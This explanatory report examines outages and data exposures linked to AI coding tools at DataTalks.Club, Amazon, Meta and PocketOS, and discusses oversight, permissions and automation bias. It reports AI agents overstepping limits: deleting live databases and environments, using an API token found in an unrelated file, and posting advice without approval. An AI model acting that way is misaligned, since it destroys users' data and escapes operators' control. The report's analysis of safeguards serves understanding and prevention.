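# Security failures and outages caused by people using AI tools on software they do not understand

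## How using AI without understanding a system leads to failures

Software engineers, system operators and company founders increasingly let AI tools write code, advise on running computer systems and change those systems directly. A coding assistant suggests code or answers technical questions for a person to act on, while a coding agent runs commands and changes files or systems itself. When the person in charge cannot judge the tool's work, or does not check it, the result can be a security hole, lost data or an outage.

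Alexey Grigorev lost a database this way on the night of 26 February 2026. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and he was moving a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. About an hour in, the agent deleted the live database behind the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that he let the command run because he thought it would remove only some duplicates from earlier that evening. AWS support staff found a backup that he could not see, and the platform came back about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but such mistakes are common and somebody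 usually catches them.

### Where people check a software change

Engineers call the live system that users depend on "production", and a copy for trying out changes "staging". Large companies put code through many steps before it reaches production. AWS (2021) described its own process to NIST, the US standards institute, by sending it an article by Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer.

In code review, a colleague on the same team reads and approves a developer's change. A chain of programs called a pipeline blocks any change that nobody has approved. The pipeline builds the software and runs unit tests, which try small pieces of code against stand-ins for the other services they would normally call. It then installs the change in several staging copies of the service, where further tests use it as a customer would. Installing a change is called deployment, and in production it happens gradually,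 first on a small fraction of the machines, serving at most a tenth of a region's requests, then region by region over four or five business days. Monitoring programs track error rates and delays throughout. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline performs a rollback, reinstalling the previous version.

Nobody watches most of these deployments. Liguori calls the code review the last manual check, where reviewers have to judge whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether the alarms would detect problems, and whether a rollback would work. The automated steps that follow therefore depend on what people understood when they wrote and reviewed the code and chose its tests and alarms. eng-practices' *What to look for in a code review*, a guide for reviewers at Google, asks them to understand what all the code does and to find someone better qualified for the parts they cannot judge, such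 as security. It also says that tests do not test themselves, so a person has to make sure they would fail when the code is broken.

Automatic rollback and alarms both have gaps. Rollback restores the old code, but not the database rows that the new code deleted. Alarms respond to errors and delays, and a web page that shows every visitor everyone else's private records may produce neither. Such a flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that it lets someone read, change or disrupt what they should not. Somebody has to find the vulnerability before developers can fix it with a software change called a patch. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of individual known vulnerabilities, and a CWE is a category in the standard list of types of software weakness.

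Small operators often have few of these safeguards. Grigorev, who worked alone, told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he kept his test and live systems in one setup because he saw no point in separating them.

### What counts as incompetent use

Incompetent use of an AI tool means relying on its output or action without having the knowledge, or making the effort, to check it. The term describes an act rather than a person's general ability. Grigorev, for example, teaches Terraform, the infrastructure tool involved in his accident, and knows the course platform very well. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 more closely. It found that whether developers understood a piece of code depended on whether they had written it, or whether it followed their team's conventions,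 rather than on their seniority.

Such an act can come from ignorance, where the person could not have checked, or from neglect, where the person could have checked but did not. Grigorev's case involved both. He did not know that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automatic backups, so he did not think to protect them. But he knew what Terraform's destroy command does and could have looked at what it was about to destroy, as he acknowledged to Rootly ("I could have checked").

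People can neglect to check AI output without realizing it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One knowingly accepted unexamined output and called the habit a "discipline problem". Another said they might not notice the lapse in busy periods. Both knew enough to check, so both cases count as neglect, but a stern reminder would probably help only the person who notices the lapse.

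Vibe coding, which means building software by describing what it should do and accepting the AI's code without reading it, is almost by design a way of using AI without understanding the system. This is harmless in a weekend project for fun, but it becomes a problem when other people's data or money depend on the software.

### Three routes to failure

**Accepting code one cannot assess.** People who cannot assess the code an AI tool gives them may test only what they can see on the screen and miss flaws that do not show there. In *AI code quality*, the developer Hall (2026) describes an agent that writes code to resend a payment request if no answer arrives. The agent leaves out an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment company recognise the second request as a repeat. The feature works in every demonstration, but if the company takes the money and its reply is lost, the program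 sends the request again and the customer pays twice. Someone who knows that a lost reply and a failed payment look identical to the sender may spot this in a minute, while anyone else has only the demonstration to go on. Tests may not help, since, as Hall observes, a test suite from the same agent can repeat the same mistaken assumption.

Many programmers seem to have been in this situation. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards, and 99.1% had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Respondents could agree with either statement after a single occasion, so the figures do not measure how often this happens, and programmers also accept buggy code from human colleagues. The figures do show that it does not happen only to amateurs.

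**Following operating advice one cannot assess.** A person asks an AI assistant how to do something on a running system and carries out the answer. A command that an engineer types straight into production can bypass review, staging and gradual rollout, leaving only the engineer's own judgment of whether the advice fits the current system. Amazon has described one such incident on its retail site, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly, but a person who opens an old page may notice its date, which an AI tool's answer may omit.

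People sometimes let an AI agent act on a system they do not fully understand. The agent works with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that establish who is making a request and what they may do. The rule of least privilege limits each person or program to the permissions its task needs. Ignoring this rule increases the blast radius, which is how much of a system one mistaken change can affect.

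Grigorev's accident happened this way. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it manages in a state file.

1. To save five or ten dollars a month, Grigorev added the new website to the course platform's existing Terraform setup. He overruled Claude Code's recommendation to keep them apart.
2. The state file was still on his old computer. With no record on the new laptop, Terraform treated everything as missing, and the agent began creating about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had switched off the permission prompts, so the work started while he was still taking in the number.
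3. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, and fetched the old state file.
4. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder. From then on, Terraform's record listed the real course platform.
5. The agent proposed replacing the piecemeal deletion with `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the record. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it go ahead.

The proposal was sensible for the record he believed was loaded. He understood the command but no longer knew the state of the system, because the agent had changed it while he was busy with the other computer.

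### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even people who are able to check it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes how fluent explanations and tidy code make an answer look more reliable than it is, so developers scrutinize it less than they would a colleague's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add what they call approval fatigue, in which a user who has to approve one prompt after another stops paying close attention to them. They also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. People presumably keep using these shortcuts because they are reasonable most of the time.

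An older and more troubling argument is that people will gradually lose the ability to check. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

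Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over from it. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They learn how a plant behaves only through practice and feedback, and classroom teaching is no substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of that time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build one. Grigorev lacked this picture when he approved the destroy command.

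Nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" fifty times in an afternoon is similar. When a computer decides faster than any person can, and on more factors, the person monitoring it can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The last of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on operator training.

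*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) grades Bainbridge's paper as directional evidence only, because it is industrial, predates modern AI and applies to code review by analogy. That caution seems right. The argument about speed fits agents on live systems much better than code review, because a reviewer, unlike the operator of a failing reactor, can set a change aside and return to it later. The argument about fading skill does not depend on time pressure, so it should apply to both, and experiments have begun to measure the effect. If anything, the problem is worse in software, because Bainbridge's operators had mostly run their plants by hand first, while many people who build applications with AI have never built one without it.

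### Three questions to put to every case

None of this shows that AI caused any particular failure. Software broke before these tools existed, and a company with an outage may have reasons to blame the tool or to protect it. Each case therefore has to face the same three questions:

- Was an AI tool's output or action in the causal chain?
- Would ordinary checks by someone who understood the system have caught the problem?
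- Could the same failure have happened without AI?

An answer about the causal chain needs evidence, such as a log, an admission or a published investigation. It is not enough that a company used AI and then had an outage. In the question about checks, "ordinary" means what a competent colleague would do on a normal working day. This standard matters because almost any mistake looks catchable to an investigator who already knows where it is.

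The easiest question to misuse is whether a failure could have happened without AI. After press reports linked an AWS interruption to an AI coding tool, Amazon replied that misconfigured access can cause incidents with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". That is true, but nearly every failure could have happened without AI, so it is more useful to ask how much more likely the tool made it. Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run destroy. He still does not blame Claude, but who is to blame is a separate question from what caused the failure.

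The AWS disruption of 19 and 20 October 2025 is a good test because it was huge and no AI tool is known to have played a part. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the DNS Planner regularly creates plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries, and three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply them. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

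That night one Enactor passed its check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check did not prevent this because it was long out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every network address for the service. The faulty state this left behind also blocked all the Enactors from applying any further plan, so people had to repair the entry by hand. Engineers call this kind of flaw a race condition, because its effect depends on the order in which simultaneous processes act.

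AWS mentions no AI tool in its account and does not discuss who wrote the faulty logic or how. Hall also attributes the outage to an automation defect, not to AI-written code, so the published evidence does not link the outage to AI. It is less clear whether ordinary checks would have caught the flaw. Acting on a check that may have gone stale is a well-known enough mistake to have its own entry in the CWE list, and a reviewer might have asked what happens if an Enactor stalls. But the eng-practices guide warns that running the code very rarely exposes race conditions, and that someone has to reason through them carefully. This one required an unlikely coincidence of timing and had stayed hidden in a system that specialists built and ran. On this evidence, the failure happened without AI, so the outage is not an example of incompetent AI use. It is also a reason to distrust any argument that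 infers from a run of large outages alone that AI caused them.

The recovery, though, was the kind of problem Bainbridge described. The DNS entries were back by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the system that manages AWS's rented servers then collapsed under the backlog, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines. New servers began to launch again around 5:30 a.m. Most services had recovered by the early afternoon, but AWS did not finish restoring some customers' databases in Redshift, its data analysis service, until about 4 a.m. the next day.

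## Outages and a data exposure at Amazon and Meta

Two months after the DynamoDB failure, AWS had a much smaller outage that did involve an AI tool. In mid-December 2025, customers in one of its two regions in mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a service that shows their AWS spending. Amazon and its critics agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether AI caused it. The same disagreement arose in March 2026, when Amazon's online store lost millions of orders within a few days, and again that month at Meta, the owner of Facebook, after an employee acted on an AI agent's advice.

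### The Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Engineers often rebuild a broken test environment because that can be quicker than finding the fault, but rebuilding a live one makes customers wait until the new environment works.

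Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that a badly configured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or without one. A spokesperson told Reuters that the outage had interrupted a single cost-management service, "not AWS generally". Amazon said the outage was limited to one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

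These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, that the change deleted a live environment, or that the repair took 13 hours. GeekWire pointed out that the company's main defence, user error rather than AI error, was already in the Financial Times article. The disagreement is over what to call the cause. Amazon blames the engineer's "broader permissions than expected", which it described as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in a reply quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

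Both sides have a stake in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has good reason to dislike a report that the tool broke Amazon's own cloud. The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, and nobody outside the company can check their account against the internal review of the outage. But the two accounts mostly agree, and where they do, they are probably right.

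### How an agent inherits an engineer's permissions

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval for the change, although Amazon would normally require it. Amazon has described the fault only as a misconfigured role, but an agent with inherited permissions can generally skip a sign-off like this:

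1. An engineer signs in. The cloud system checks the engineer's credentials and assigns a role, which is a named list of permitted actions.
2. The engineer starts the agent in the same session. The agent's commands now carry the engineer's credentials, so the cloud system treats them as the engineer's own.
3. The agent produces a plan that includes deleting something, and sends the command.
4. The cloud system compares the command with the role. If the role permits deletion, the system deletes. It does not test whether the deletion is sensible.
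5. No colleague sees the command. Colleagues review changes that go through the deployment pipeline, and this one went straight to production.

The agent does not have to bypass any safeguard. The rule about a second approver applied to the pipeline, or was perhaps only a custom, and nothing in the role enforced it. A custom may be enough for years with human engineers, because someone about to delete a live service will usually mention it to a colleague first, even if the system would let them go ahead. An agent does this only if somebody has built the step in, so an overly broad role that was harmless when an engineer used it can become dangerous when the engineer lets an agent use it.

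This may also explain an oddity in the reports. The Financial Times described a second approval as the normal requirement, yet Amazon listed mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added after the outage. Both can be true if Amazon already required approval for pipeline changes but some roles let engineers into production without it. The Decoder thought the late arrival of these safeguards was hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That seems a little harsh, since a company should fix a gap in its access rules whichever tool exposed it. But the late safeguards do suggest that the engineer was not solely at fault, since somebody had set up the role and the company had left the second check optional.

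Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, and that users configure what it may do. Such a prompt is a weaker check than peer review because it goes to the engineer who started the task and wants it finished, while a colleague has less stake in finishing it. The engineer may also have approved whole classes of action in advance, as Grigorev had before he lost his database. Amazon did not say in its statements whether a prompt appeared in December or, if one did, whether the engineer read it.

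An alternative is to give the agent its own identity with a narrower role, which applies least privilege to the agent instead of its operator. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes something close to this on Amazon's Kiro team, where an agent investigates alarms from the system that carries Kiro's requests to its AI models. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can put the rest behind a gate. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in less than fourteen minutes, and the engineer on call had to read it and decide what to do.

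The figure would be lower for the kind of job Kiro had in December, because repairing a fault involves less reading than investigating one. But it suggests that an agent can do a lot of useful operational work without the power to delete anything. This arrangement leaves the engineer in the position Bainbridge worried about, judging a conclusion in the middle of the night without having worked towards it. However, a wrong conclusion takes effect only if the engineer chooses to act on it, and the system is still running while they decide.

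### The shop outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week at the start of March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Business Insider took figures for two of the incidents from internal documents, and NDTV repeated those figures.

On 2 March, Amazon's shop showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide. They attributed it partly to Q, Amazon's AI assistant for developers. On 5 March, the shop lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change to production without following the formal process for documenting and approving it. NDTV reports no AI role in that outage.

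The second of these dates matches the failure that shoppers noticed most. For nearly six hours, customers could not complete purchases, look at their accounts or see prices, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026).

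Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the outage with no reported AI role as in the one linked to Q. "Lost orders" is presumably an estimate of the shortfall against a normal day. Some of those customers will have come back later, but that is unlikely to close a gap this large. Much of the coverage combined the incidents under headlines about AI, which gave readers the impression that AI had stopped people shopping for six hours, but nothing published about the 5 March outage supports that.

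Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, told staff in an email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He asked them to attend a weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March for a "deep dive" into the problems. Attendance is normally optional. Reporters called the meeting mandatory, while Amazon called it routine.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

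Amazon responded with a public statement that the outages reviewed at the meeting had all happened over one week and had separate causes. It said that only one, in which advice was inferred from an outdated wiki, involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI.

Amazon gave no date for the wiki incident, and Roytburg, Rogelberg and NDTV do not link it to the outage of 2 March, in which Q reportedly played a part. The headline of Roytburg's article connects the bad advice to the website's crashes in general, which goes further than Amazon's statement.

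It is still a reasonable guess that the two descriptions are of the same event. They must be if Business Insider's documents are right that Q contributed to the 2 March incident, Amazon is right that only one of that week's incidents involved AI, and Amazon counted the 2 March incident among them. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For instance, Amazon might have used a stricter definition of "involved" in its public statement than its engineers used in their internal review. Until someone with direct knowledge confirms the link, the 120,000 lost orders should not be attributed to an old wiki page.

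Two parts of Amazon's statement are also hard to reconcile. Amazon says the cause of the incident "was unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. A paragraph later, it explains that the user error was following an AI tool's wrong advice. By Amazon's account, the tool drew a wrong inference from an outdated page, an engineer acted on it, and the company's systems let the mistake spread. Amazon calls only the last of these the cause. That makes some sense for an operations team, which would rather limit the damage from every mistake than trace the origin of each one, but the AI tool's advice was still related to the incident.

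The word "inferred" also suggests that the tool produced the wrong instruction by interpreting or combining what it found, rather than by copying it from the wiki page. If so, an engineer who had read the page directly might have reached a different conclusion, or found nothing definite enough to act on. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one word in a press statement and Amazon has not published the page, the question or the answer.

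Public worry about AI in software has mostly been about generated code, and a company could respond by reviewing that code more strictly. That would not have helped here, since according to the statement none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The engineer had asked an AI tool a question and received an answer, which many people would regard as the most cautious way to use one.

### What Amazon and the press still dispute

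The Financial Times reported two AWS outages involving AI tools, one that affected Cost Explorer and another that involved Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been "at least two production outages", both small and "entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the Q Developer incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then said in its public rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

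Amazon denies only that the incident belonged to AWS, not that it happened. The Financial Times repeated its count of incidents in March. AWS's full statement to The Decoder gives that count slight support because it describes safeguards added "following these events", although the plural could just be careless drafting. Which division had the outage matters to AWS's reputation but has little bearing on whether AI tools contribute to outages, which Amazon has said less about.

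**The deleted reference to generative AI.** Treadwell's team prepared a briefing note for the March meeting. An early version described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius". The contributing factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards. Somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg credits the report of this removal to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits it to CNBC.

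The published reports do not establish whether the text was deleted from the draft because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Amazon's statement that one incident involved AI would suggest the text was wrong if the note had covered only that week. But the note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, a period the statement does not address. The early draft is therefore decent evidence that someone senior in the retail business thought AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, because the reports do not say how many incidents were in the pattern or how many of them involved AI.

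**Senior sign-off.** According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in the same note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg that there is no such requirement. In its public statement, it said that reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools are false and that the Financial Times corrected some of its early assertions. Perhaps the note contained a proposal that Amazon dropped. The newspaper may instead have misread a general review rule as one specific to AI-assisted changes, since the new approval rules that Amazon introduced at about the same time do not mention AI.

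### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 systems that Amazon classes as Tier 1, meaning their failure can directly affect shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples. In the internal document that Business Insider obtained, Treadwell called the measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of Amazon's shop.

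According to NDTV, the rules require two people to review an engineer's work before the change goes ahead. The engineer must also use an internal tool that documents the change and records its approval, and the change must pass through an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. For the longer term, Treadwell promised "deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule that always produces the same result for the same change, such as a block on any deployment without a recorded approval. An agentic safeguard uses an AI model to examine the change, so it may catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but its results for the same change may vary.

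These rules apply to every engineer who changes a Tier 1 system, with or without AI. Amazon's denial that it introduced approval requirements for AI users may therefore be accurate, even though the company requires two reviewers for its most important software. But someone who read only the denial would not guess that Amazon had just tightened approvals.

The rules suit the 5 March outage very well because that change bypassed the documentation and approval process. A deterministic block would have stopped it without anyone having to understand the code. The rules suit the wiki incident less well. A second or third engineer might know that the page was out of date, but if the reviewers check the plan by asking the same AI tool or reading the same wiki, it will look correct. Extra reviewers help when they know something the author didn't, but it is easier to require two reviewers than to ensure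 they have that knowledge.

Friction also slows engineers down, which is presumably why Amazon limited it to 335 systems and three months. NDTV reports that AI has let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which has strained the usual reviews. Requiring two reviewers gives the same people more to review. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's account may not be true of the whole company, but if it is even partly right, requiring more reviewers would not change that habit.

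### Targets for AI use, and fewer staff

Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI tools for months before the outages. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that the company told staff in November it did not plan to support more coding tools from other firms, and asked them for feedback to improve its own. Engadget reports that leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

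A target of this kind measures how often people use a tool, not whether they check its output. That is a reason to expect more unchecked use, but nobody has shown that the engineers in any of these incidents were trying to meet the target. They may have used the tools because they found them useful, as engineers at companies without targets do. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that many of Amazon's developers wanted more AI than they were getting and resented the limits on using Anthropic's Claude Code at work. Amazon later made rival tools available. Its spokesperson said that teams still mainly used Kiro and that 83 percent of the company's engineers used it.

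*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. An engineer who causes an outage does badly by that standard, however much AI they used, so it should encourage engineers to check their work, which the weekly target did not.

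Amazon was also cutting jobs. Roytburg lists more than 27,000 cuts between 2022 and 2023, about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, mostly of middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units were handling more "Sev2" incidents each day, problems that need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

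The engineers would be well placed to see the effects of layoffs, but people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also be quick to blame the cuts. Layoffs could plausibly have contributed to the failures in this section, because the person who knew that a wiki page was obsolete may have left, and the remaining staff may have no time for a careful review. But nobody has published evidence that this happened in any of the March incidents, and a company can have an outdated wiki however many people it employs. Both Amazon's denial and its engineers' complaint will remain unproven until someone compares incident rates in units that lost many people with those in units that lost few.

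### The exposure at Meta

The failure at Meta also began with a wrong answer to a technical question. The Information first reported the incident in March 2026, based on internal messages and an incident report, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that it had happened. An employee had posted the question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent then posted its advice as a reply without the engineer's approval.

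The employee who had asked the question then took the action the agent recommended, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. This led to some engineers gaining access to systems they had no permission to see. The systems held sensitive company and user data. The access lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* and more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

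Meta's spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. This is compatible with The Information's report, because data can be exposed to the wrong people for two hours without any of them looking at it. Those people were Meta employees, who are easier to trace than strangers on the internet. The lapse in access control was serious but seems to have done little harm, perhaps partly because of luck.

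The agent's unauthorized act was to publish a forum post, though several headlines called it "rogue", as if it had broken into a database. It apparently had the ability to post as well as to read, which removed a check. Had the agent given its analysis only to the engineer who requested it, that engineer could have read it first and perhaps noticed the mistake. A team that puts checks on an agent's risky actions, as Somarouthu's does, might well have allowed the post, because a post changes nothing in production directly, although this one influenced what a colleague did there.

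In the wiki case at Amazon, too, a person followed an AI tool's bad advice on a running system, and the system allowed the effects to spread further than they should have. As far as the statement shows, Amazon's engineer dealt with the tool's advice directly. At Meta, two people could have checked the answer, but the agent posted it without going through the one who had asked for the analysis. That left the judgment to the employee who had posted the question, who was probably the person in the conversation least likely to know the answer.

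Alarms for errors and delays can miss a data exposure like Meta's, whereas customers soon complain when a shop stops taking orders.

### The incidents and the three questions

The table applies the three attribution questions to each incident. The wiki incident has its own row because its link to 2 March is a guess.

| Incident | Was AI in the causal chain? | Would ordinary checks have caught the problem? | Could it have happened without AI? |
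|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes. Amazon accepts that an AI tool took part but calls this a coincidence. | Very probably, if a colleague had seen the plan. | Yes, but it seems much less likely. |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March 2026 | Reportedly, as one contributor. | Unclear without an account of the change. | Unclear, for the same reason. |
| Amazon's outdated wiki, early March 2026 | Yes, on Amazon's description of events. | Probably, if someone had checked how current the advice was. | Yes, fairly easily. |
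| Amazon's shop, 5 March 2026 | No source reports it. | Probably. The change skipped the approval process. | Yes, and on the evidence it did. |
| Meta, March 2026 | Yes, according to Meta's incident report as described by The Information. | Probably, if someone who knew the system had read the advice first. | Yes, but perhaps not that day. |

The outage of 5 March hit Amazon in the same week and lost by far the most orders of the five. It happened without AI, when a person deployed a change without approval. This counts against the view that AI is the main threat to Amazon's shop. It also gives some support to Amazon's view that its access and approval controls were the real weakness, since those controls failed both with and without AI.

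That view is least convincing for the Cost Explorer outage. Amazon is right that any tool or person could have misused an overly broad role, but the outage also required a decision to delete a live environment. An engineer could have held the same permissions for years without causing an outage. An engineer working by hand would have had to think of deleting the environment, type the command and accept the consequences, and most would have looked for a smaller repair first. The problem was apparent without hindsight, since a competent colleague would question a proposal to delete a live service and rebuild it.

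If the senior AWS employee is right that engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", this was incompetent use by neglect. AWS engineers can be expected to know what deleting an environment does, so they were able to judge the plan, but they apparently did not look at it or looked only briefly.

Amazon says it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it has given no figures to support this. Testing the claim would require comparing how often changes failed when agents made them with direct access to production and when engineers made similar changes by hand. Amazon probably has the records to do this. Without such a comparison, "no evidence" could mean that the company looked and found no difference, or that it did not look. The question also applies to other companies, since small firms [have since lost] customer data to agents with similar access.

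The wiki incident and the Meta exposure are harder to judge because the advice may have looked sensible. The usual check is to ask whoever runs the system whether the advice fits its current state, or to try the change on a staging copy first. A trial would probably reveal an instruction that breaks something, but it might not reveal one that gives too many people access unless someone tested what an unauthorized employee could see.

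Both incidents could also have happened without AI, since people often follow outdated pages and give colleagues wrong answers on forums. The tools probably made wrong answers more frequent. When an employee posts a difficult question, most colleagues who do not know the answer stay silent, and the question waits for someone who knows or thinks they know. An agent that replies to every question it receives removes this unplanned filter.

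## Production databases deleted by coding agents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their businesses. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had a similar loss in July 2025, as did Grigorev's DataTalks.Club in February 2026. All three eventually recovered their data, but for a time each had reason to think it was permanently lost.

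### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Rental firms use PocketOS to take reservations and payments, track vehicles and keep customer records. The company kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote its code in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The founder of PocketOS posted an account on X the next day. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

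1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login that did not fit.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage on Railway that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
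4. It sent Railway a single web request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data, along with the backups of that data. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, which got its software working again but lacked three months of reservations and new accounts. Stripe, the payment company, still had records of PocketOS's newest customers and kept billing them for the lost accounts.

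When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. The "30 hours" in the press coverage refers to that wait, not to how long the software was down. The missing data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane.

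A usable copy had therefore existed throughout, and most of the delay came from reaching someone who could restore it. Crane said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but Crane's own post seems to contradict this, since it reports an earlier reply from Cooper that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

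Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be careful with details that came from the chatbot. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account, which may not match what produced the action.

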